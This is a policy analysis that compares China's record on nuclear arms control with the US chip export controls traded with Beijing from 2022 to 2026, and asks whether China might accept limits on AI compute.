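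The United States eventually suggested an exchange. In June 1966 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, said an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the test ban. China had itself called for such promises, but the newspaper dismissed this one as "a fraud" to draw China into the treaty, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

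### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred all other members from having them. China was one of the five, but it stayed out for 24 years. Sha told Heilmann that many people thought the treaty discriminatory. Other countries had also negotiated it before Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations. "Why should we join?" he said, describing the thinking of the time.

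China joined in March 1992. It had a few hundred warheads at most, against more than 10,000 American ones, and the treaty did not require it to give up any. Sha said China joined because the superpowers had been signing one arms agreement after another and "the trend was very clear". He thought a big country should at least show that it was willing. Deng Xiaoping's opening to the outside world had also made officials less suspicious of foreign institutions. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, joined the same year, so China would otherwise have been the only one still outside.

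In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The other four nuclear powers pressed China to support an indefinite extension, and Sha had worked towards one with the American envoy, Thomas Graham. But just before the conference, Beijing decided to support an extension of only 25 years. Sha says he got the decision reversed after arriving in New York by pointing out to his colleagues that almost 100 of the 178 members were already sponsoring an indefinite extension, more than the majority it needed. Many of them were poor countries friendly to China, and he argued that opposing them would be "politically wrong".

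Sha was recalling events from two decades earlier, and his account flatters him. But if he is right, American pressure worked largely through other countries. Graham had visited about 100 capitals to win support, and Beijing gave way when it realized it would be voting against its friends.

### A final test, then a ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground, so it restricted China's weapons in a way that the NPT did not. In October 1993 China promised to help complete the treaty by 1996, and it continued testing while it negotiated. It carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium starting the next day. In a *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996), the government said that the country had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" and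 was responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. China signed the treaty that September.

The timing suggests that China joined because it already had the nuclear weapons it needed. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note that China's tests in the 1990s helped develop the warhead that its DF-31 intercontinental missiles now carry. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Zou Yunhua, a Chinese arms control specialist, lists three reasons for China's decision: its effective nuclear force, a wish to keep up with the world trend, and a need for peaceful surroundings in which its economy could grow.

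But China also gave something up. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* compared how mature each country's nuclear programme was and concluded that a ban would restrict China more than the other nuclear powers. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had "exerted great pressure upon China" during the talks. China was by then the last of the five still testing. It probably completed the tests it most wanted and then accepted a treaty it did not entirely like, because standing alone would have been embarrassing.

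Chinese diplomats also obtained some protection. Zou writes that they fought hard against possible abuses of on-site inspection and insisted that the treaty take effect only after every country capable of testing had joined. Forty-four named countries have to ratify it, and neither China nor the United States has done so. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Sha said, according to The Independent, that American approval would "facilitate" China's.

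In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China's ambassador called the charge "completely groundless". If the accusation is true, the most demanding nuclear limit China has accepted has restrained it less than it appears to.

China signed the CTBT when the United States had dozens of times as many warheads, so it did not need equal numbers to consider its arsenal sufficient. A fairly small nuclear force can deter a much larger one if some of it would survive an attack. This should encourage anyone hoping China will accept unequal limits on compute, but a country whose firms compete to build better AI models has no obvious point at which it has enough compute.

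### Refusing three-way talks

In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, against about 3,750 usable American warheads. Beijing replied that its arsenal was too small to belong in such talks.

In *俄美的核力量、核战略与核谈判*, a study of Russian and American nuclear forces and negotiations, Han Kedi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned that if the two countries failed to bring in a third party, they might limit missiles in Europe but remain free to deploy them in Asia. China still refused to take part despite this risk.

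China was also building more warheads. The Pentagon's estimate passed 400 in its 2022 report, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 in January 2026. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's later figure for that year. The American stockpile is still about 3,700, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues.

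The Chinese nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, as Semafor reported in *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*. If Zhao is right, Chinese leaders responded to American superiority by building up their own strength, much as Acheson had responded to Soviet power.

The two governments held official arms control consultations in November 2023, but China did not follow up on them. In July 2024 it suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing knew that Washington wanted the talks and withheld them to protest the sales, so it was using arms control itself as leverage. Neither a shortage of warheads nor the consequences of refusing explains this very well.

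New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That month China again rejected three-way disarmament talks, according to Anadolu Agency's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026). In April China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the idea "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). It said that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep and verifiable cuts, and that all the nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It also objected to Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the United States launched in 2025. If that system could stop some Chinese missiles, this kind of American strength would increase the number China needs to be sure of retaliating.

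On 19 November Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders set no timetable and announced no talks on reductions, as Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

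Beijing may have become a little more flexible. The Arms Control Association points out in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi, in a short speech, did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return. If that cut came entirely from the usable stockpile, the United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has now. Trump's remark is weak evidence, and Xi may simply have left out a familiar line. But if China did propose that exchange, it was willing to stop building while still well behind, provided the United States also made cuts.

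### Arms control as struggle

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He writes that they also say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, uses these views to argue for tighter chip controls. "Struggle" sounds fiercer in English than in Communist Party usage, where officials apply it to everything from diplomacy to fighting corruption.

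Several Chinese specialists are similarly suspicious of American and Russian motives. In *大国竞争驱动下的美俄核战略调整*, a study of changes in American and Russian nuclear strategy, Luo (2020) finds that both countries had sped up the modernisation of their weapons, lowered the threshold for using them and left Cold War treaties. Luo, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, attributes this partly to a revival of the idea that nuclear weapons can win wars, and recommends that China adjust its own nuclear posture in response. Han thinks that both countries seek overwhelming nuclear superiority.

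The Chinese historian Zhao Xuegong (2021) writes in *核武器与冷战时期美国对苏联的政策* that the United States repeatedly used its nuclear weapons to press the Soviet Union for political and diplomatic concessions. In his account, the American pursuit of superiority fed an arms race, and leaders in both countries saw that limits were vital only after it had brought them to the edge of nuclear war. Fear therefore led both the stronger and the weaker side to arms control.

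Wu Riqiang of Renmin University takes a more favourable view in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*. He argues that regular dialogue and openness about military programmes helped Washington and Moscow build confidence and avoid miscalculation. He wants Beijing to learn from this as it develops an approach to arms control that protects its own interests. It's hard to know which of these writers, if any, Xi listens to. Tong Zhao says many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

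The claim about Soviet decline is only partly convincing. START did favour the United States, but the Soviet economy was in trouble long before Gorbachev made his concessions. Whether Chinese leaders believe the claim matters more for negotiators than whether it is true. If they do believe it, they will consider a limit most dangerous when China is weak, because they will expect the worst terms then. Pressure might then make them less willing to sign, the opposite of what McGuire hopes.

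McGuire also thinks that Chinese leaders are sceptical of arms control partly because they never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow had signed the 1963 test ban and an agreement to set up a hotline. But Sha's recollections suggest that Chinese leaders had faced nuclear danger themselves, from American threats during the Korean War and the crises of the 1950s. They concluded from those threats that China needed a bomb.

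### Enough weapons or too high a cost

The table sets out China's main decisions. The warhead figures are approximate.

| China's decision | Warheads: China, United States | Did China have what it needed? | Was refusing costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the test ban, 1963 | 0, over 25,000 | No | Not very, since the embargo applied anyway |
| Joins the NPT, 1992 | A few hundred at most, over 10,000 | Mostly, and it could keep its weapons | Yes, it would have been the only nuclear power of the five outside |
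| Signs the CTBT, 1996 | A few hundred at most, over 10,000 | Mostly, after its last tests | Yes, it was the last of the five to stop testing |
| Refuses three-way talks, 2019–20 | Low 200s, 3,750 | Apparently not, since it was building more | Not very |
| Suspends consultations, 2024 | 600, 3,700 | Apparently not, but the talks set no limits | Not very |

Both explanations fit the first four cases. China refused in 1963 and in 2019–20, when it wanted more weapons and had little to lose by refusing. It joined in 1992 and 1996, when it had a working nuclear force and staying out would have isolated it. The two conditions appeared together each time, so these cases can't show which mattered more. The reasoning could also be circular, because it is easy to decide that China had enough weapons after seeing that it signed. The government's statement in 1996 that its force was effective reduces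 this risk a little.

The pressure on China in the 1990s also differed from what the strength argument recommends. The United States was far ahead, but it was reducing its arsenal and had stopped its own tests. Refusing would have left China almost alone against rules that most other countries supported, including many developing countries whose good opinion it valued.

In these cases, China never accepted a limit after the United States widened its lead. Since 2020 it has instead built more warheads. But there are only a few cases, and Washington never used anything like the chip controls to try to force China into nuclear talks. The record therefore does not show whether a severe, lasting chip shortage could change Beijing's mind.

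### The pledge on human control

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Chatham House, in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), says the statement helped by reducing concerns that major nuclear powers might consider automating decisions to use nuclear weapons.

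Neither country had to give up anything it was using. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the Central Military Commission tightly controls the country's nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. They add that Xi's purge of military leaders, including commanders of the missile force, makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. Since Xi is so wary of his own generals, he probably had no plans to let software decide on a launch. Kristensen and Korda write that analysts generally assume nuclear forces use AI mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

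The statement also doesn't provide for inspections, and it lets both countries use AI to advise the people who decide. China has made other promises of this kind. In 1998 it and the United States declared they would not aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and in 2009 China agreed with Russia to give notice of missile launches. Such promises can make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but they did not change China's forces.

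The pledge is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept a mutual compute limit, because a Chinese government would have made it whether it was ready to accept such a limit or determined never to. McGuire calls the pledge sensible and important but does not consider it a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. A compute limit would deprive Chinese firms of models or chips that they would otherwise have had.

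The CTBT is a closer comparison, because China gave up tests it could have used to improve its weapons. But it did so after the United States had stopped testing, and under a treaty that applied the same ban to both countries.

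## What US chip controls have been traded for, 2022 to 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the United States has relaxed or suspended several of its chip controls on China. In exchange, it has received rare earths, a share of Nvidia's sales and a truce in a trade war. No official account of these deals mentions a limit on AI. The Biden administration, which introduced the controls in 2022, had not presented them as something to trade.

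### As large a lead as possible

In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change in the thinking behind export controls (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The United States had used a "sliding scale", he said, and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a two-generation lead, this new aim had no point at which the government could stop. Sixty years earlier, Coral Bell had criticised Western rearmament for the same lack of a stopping point.

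Sullivan also said that export controls could be "a new strategic asset", but he did not suggest lifting them in return for anything. He was thinking of Russia, whose army, he said, had been reduced to using chips from dishwashers. He wanted controls to harm adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces.

The Commerce Department issued the rules three weeks later, on 7 October. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, or anything intended for a Chinese supercomputer. They also required one to supply factories there that made advanced logic chips (16 nanometres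 or below) or some kinds of memory. If the factory was Chinese-owned, the application faced a "presumption of denial", meaning the bureau would normally refuse it.

Only one part of the package offered relief in return for different behaviour, and all the bureau wanted from Beijing there was help in enforcing the controls. American officials visit foreign buyers to check that they are who they claim to be, and a foreign government can block these visits. If a government did so for 60 days, the bureau would now put the buyer on a watch list, and after another 60-day process it could move the buyer to a much stricter list. The bureau took nine companies off the watch list that day because they had met its requirements.

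Nobody in the Biden administration seems to have said in 2022 that the controls might be traded for limits on AI. Few people in government were thinking about such limits, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November. The administration also needed Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to adopt similar controls. It would have had trouble persuading them if it had said it might soon trade its own away. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to relax the controls. She refused, saying the United States did not negotiate on national security.

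### Chips come up in Geneva

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss the dangers of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the meeting at Woodside, California, six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which came to discuss technical risks and included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, takes his role as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks.

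The official American and Chinese accounts of the talks differ on chips. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, Watson (2024) said that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but she did not mention export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI, according to a translation by Geopolitechs.

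Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

So it was China that connected chips with AI safety. These accounts contain no Chinese offer to take safety more seriously if Washington relaxed the controls, although China's complaint could have been an opening bid for such a deal. The Americans had not come to bargain over chips. The controls clearly made the conversation harder, because a country that is already withholding computing power arouses suspicion when it also proposes safety limits. But they were not the only obstacle. Sullivan thought the Chinese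 found the idea of losing control of an AI system "a bit abstract", and they might have been just as uninterested if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons that November did not cover chips. On 2 December the Biden administration again tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and ammunition, to the United States.

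### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to each round of controls with a new product just inside the limits. When the 2022 rules stopped it from selling the A100 and H100 to China, it offered the A800 and H800. New rules in October 2023 restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20. At the precision engineers often use for training, an H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models.

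In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chips in China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion from the ban, which lasted three months.

China had found a strong response by then. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Chinese companies refine about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and some Western carmakers were soon short of magnets. In late May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. At talks in London in June, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster, and in early July Washington lifted the software restrictions. Less than two weeks later Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license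 the H20.

American officials gave several reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of the deal on magnets. He also said China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the H20 ban had been a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks.

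If Bessent was right, the administration used the H20 ban roughly as Kissinger had hoped to use the Safeguard missile defence, though it traded the ban away much faster and for something different. But officials may have banned the chip because they were worried about supercomputers, found that Beijing wanted it back, and only then called the ban a tactic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump hard to lift it.

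In August the administration made the licences conditional on Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD giving the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. Beijing was not a party to the deal and conceded nothing. The payment also did not address the concern behind the original ban, which was that the chips could be used in military supercomputers.

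### A truce over minerals

That autumn each government tried to gain leverage with new measures, and they ended up trading those measures for each other. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

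Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the new blacklist rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies. That was an exaggeration, because the licensing system China had introduced in April stayed in place.

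In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes Busan as a mutual promise to avoid major escalation, especially through American controls on chips and equipment or Chinese controls on minerals. If he is right, the two governments had begun to treat chip controls and mineral controls as parts of one bargain. Washington was giving up restrictions to regain the supply of rare earths it had until April.

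### The H200 for a quarter of the revenue

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 does about 6.7 times as many operations a second and has more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. Trump said Xi had responded positively, but he did not mention anything China would do in return.

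The Commerce Department set out the conditions in January 2026. A laboratory in the United States would have to test the chips, and buyers could not use them for military purposes. The testing also helped the government collect its money, because it brought the chips, which are made in Taiwan, into the United States on their way to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the country.

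Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). If all ten had bought their full allowance at an assumed $30,000 a chip, they would have spent about $22.5 billion, of which the US government would have received about $5.6 billion. On the assumptions used earlier for a training run, one company's full allowance could carry out about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

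In July 2026 a US trade official said that very few of the chips had gone to China and Hong Kong combined, and in September Chinese customs officers were still blocking them, Stan reports.

### Why Beijing turned the chips away

The Chinese government had treated the H20 the same way. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia said it did not. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

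Lizzi Lee, another Asia Society researcher who contributed to DigiChina, describes an argument inside the Chinese government. The leading AI companies want American chips because Chinese ones still cannot replace them for some kinds of work. Security officials fear that buying American chips will deepen China's dependence on the United States, which Lutnick had publicly said he wanted. They will tolerate the purchases only as a short-term measure while the domestic industry grows. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 has less reason to struggle with a Huawei chip, and Huawei needs customers to improve.

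Washington had also allowed the H20, banned it, and allowed it again in less than two years, so a company that planned around American chips was taking a serious risk. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in the same collection, adds that Nvidia's supply chain runs through Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory and would rather not rely on.

Beijing may also have been bargaining, since looking eager usually weakens a buyer's position. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei needs that memory for its own AI chips, so the request fits the indigenisation policy much better than buying H200s does.

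In a negotiation over AI limits, the value of a US concession depends on how much the Chinese leadership wants it, and the leadership apparently puts a low value on the H200. It may even see the chip as a threat to China's own industry. Promising more H200s would therefore gain the United States very little. The controls as a whole may still give Washington leverage, because what Beijing refused was older chips that the United States could cut off again at any moment. It might concede more for memory, chipmaking equipment or a supply it could trust. Lee also thinks that a severe enough shortage could make the government more willing to let the chips in.

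### Beijing, May 2026

AI safety returned to the agenda because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times report, alarm about it in Washington and Beijing led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. Lee writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as hype, then began to worry that American companies might build powerful cyberattack tools, refuse to share them, and leave Chinese networks exposed.

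This is close to what the simple bargaining model predicts, because a new danger made both sides readier to talk. Supporters of negotiating from strength could reply that the chip controls helped put the United States ahead, and that China was frightened because the model was American. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He added that leaders of the top Chinese laboratories had complained openly about their lack of compute. The US lead may well have made China more interested, but China agreed only to talk.

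Trump was lukewarm even about that. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". He also said several times that the United States was leading by a lot. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal that would not restrict either government. Geopolitechs quotes both interviews.

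On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. The US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan. The leaders also created a Board of Trade, which will apparently deal only with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that this leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls to be discussed elsewhere, if at all. So if the American account is accurate, nobody in Beijing linked chip controls to AI safety.

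### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit in September produced the first standing arrangements on AI between the two countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed the results. The seventh was a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fifth covered trade, including an extension of the truce. The list does not mention chip controls under either heading, or anywhere else. (The eighth item was two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.)

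The White House's account matches on AI, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government has said what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) concluded that the leaders had made no progress on regulating AI.

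Bessent had negotiated both the incident channel and the trade truce, so he could easily have linked them. Nothing published suggests that he did, but official lists leave out failed proposals, so he may have tried in private.

The truce was due to end in November, and the leaders extended it only to 10 January 2027, putting off the harder questions about minerals and technology restrictions. Bessent said China had bought the soybeans it promised but had fallen behind on other farm goods. US officials also complained that China was delivering fewer rare earths than agreed, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). By these accounts, the US had not received everything it was promised in return for the relief it had given a year before.

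### Shenzhen and the rule on remote access

Days before Trump's next meeting with Xi, his administration tightened the controls again, this time targeting remote access to chips, which the earlier rules had not stopped. The new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the rule, sat on either side of Trump.

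The meeting was still friendly. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump called him "my friend" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). But the chip dispute remained unresolved. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

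China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the talks. Trump said both countries wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in writing, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Nobody described the new chip rule as pressure for an AI agreement or offered to withdraw it in exchange for one.

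The rule could still become useful in bargaining. If Chinese companies can no longer rent good chips abroad, they will press their government harder to let them import some, and an H200 licence may become more valuable. Washington could also offer to suspend the new restriction. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was "very important" to China. If she is right, Beijing might concede more for a promise of no further controls than for the chips it has been turning back at customs.

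### What the trades did to American credibility

The table lists the main exchanges. In the last two columns it is fairly hard to find anything that lasted.

| Date | What Washington relaxed | What it received | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software | Faster approval of rare-earth exports | China announced wider mineral controls in October |
| July and August 2025 | The H20 ban | Magnets, by Lutnick's account, and 15% of revenue | China discouraged purchases |
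| November 2025 | The wider blacklist, suspended for a year | China's October mineral controls, suspended for a year | US officials complained of short deliveries |
| December 2025 | The ban on the H200 | 25% of revenue | China blocked most of the chips |

These trades have one advantage for anyone who hopes to exchange chips for AI limits. After Raimondo refused to bargain over the controls in 2023, Chinese officials had good reason to think Washington never would. They now know that an American president will relax the controls if he likes the terms.

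They also know what terms he has accepted. Beijing got relief by restricting minerals and then agreeing to supply them again, a much smaller sacrifice than limiting its own AI companies. It can do this again for as long as American factories depend on Chinese rare earths. Xi would have little reason to offer a limit on AI in exchange for relief he can get by resuming mineral exports. Triolo calls this kind of escalation "a dead end" that damages everyone without giving either side stable leverage, and he doubts that the United States can end its dependence quickly. Others in Washington are more hopeful. If they are right, China's best response to the chip controls will weaken as new mines and refineries open elsewhere.

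Each concession also leaves the United States with less to offer. Now that it has approved the H200, it would next have to offer better chips, memory or equipment, which would help China most. It could instead withdraw the licences and offer them again, roughly as it did with the H20, but China would value relief less if it kept being withdrawn. The Chinese government can now believe that the United States will lift a restriction, but it has good reason to doubt that the restriction will stay lifted.

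The revenue-sharing deals will also make it harder for the United States to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales of their own. It had justified the controls to its allies on security grounds, then let Nvidia sell the chips for a fee that did nothing to reduce the security risk.

In the administration's defence, carmakers and weapons manufacturers needed magnets in 2025, and a limit on AI would not have supplied them. Washington also kept the strongest part of its position, which is its controls on the best chips and most of its controls on equipment. No American official is known to have proposed trading chips for AI limits, so the record does not show whether China would refuse.

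## The 2026 argument for tighter controls now and limits later

While the Trump administration was trading chip controls for magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue, several Americans outside government were arguing that pressure on China's AI industry could lead to an agreement on AI itself. Some expect a bigger American lead to frighten Beijing into accepting limits. Others want the lead mainly so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Most of them would keep the chip controls after a deal rather than offer them in exchange for one.

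### McGuire's maximum pressure

McGuire's version of the argument, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, is the closest to Acheson's. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. He argues that Chinese leaders worry less about terrorists misusing AI than about falling further behind the United States, which he estimates is about eight months ahead. In his view, they believe they can catch up, so they will refuse any limit that makes this harder.

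He also holds that computing power matters more to AI than anything else, and that Chinese companies still depend on the United States for it. They buy American chips, rent them abroad, smuggle them, or make their own with American equipment. He argues that Washington could stop all this if it chose to, and that its lead might then grow to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would face a wide and growing gap and see American AI as a serious threat, so they would want to negotiate even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to keep their own promises, because better American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating.

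McGuire rejects relaxing the controls and letting China catch up, which he sees as a gamble on Chinese goodwill. He also rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change minds in Beijing, which he sees as a gamble on a disaster. For now he would allow a dialogue only about safety, and he would tell Beijing from the start that export controls were not on the agenda. He compares supplying China with chips to helping the Soviet Union develop nuclear weapons, which suggests that he would keep the controls even after a deal. In return for its own limits, China would get some restraint on American AI.

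McGuire explains why China would want such a deal, but says much less about why the United States would. He writes that China "would have little leverage in these negotiations" and doesn't treat this as an obstacle. Yet an American president with a two-year lead would be slowing his own companies for a country that could do little to him if he refused. He might still agree because he feared AI itself, and McGuire says that a terrorist group with an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries. But that danger also exists with an eight-month lead, so this reason for a deal doesn't depend on maximum pressure.

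Fear may also push China toward confrontation. The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which said that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. McGuire answers that a small gap is more dangerous, because China could then use its own AI to threaten the United States. Both risks may be real. The Soviet Union responded to the Pershing II first by walking out of the talks and later by signing a treaty, so we cannot predict China's response from fear alone.

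Chinese officials may not take the same lesson from the Cold War either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it resembles what McGuire himself reports about Chinese military strategists.

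### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible futures, one with the United States far ahead in AI and one with China nearly level. Like McGuire, the company considers computing power the most important ingredient. It thinks Chinese developers have stayed close partly through smuggled and rented chips, and partly through distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fake accounts with an American company, collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. If Washington stopped both, it might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

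The paper gives two reasons to think this would make AI safer. When the race is close, companies hurry to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A big lead would relieve that pressure without any agreement from China. It is hard to say how much it would help, because American companies also race one another, and a two-year lead over China would not change that.

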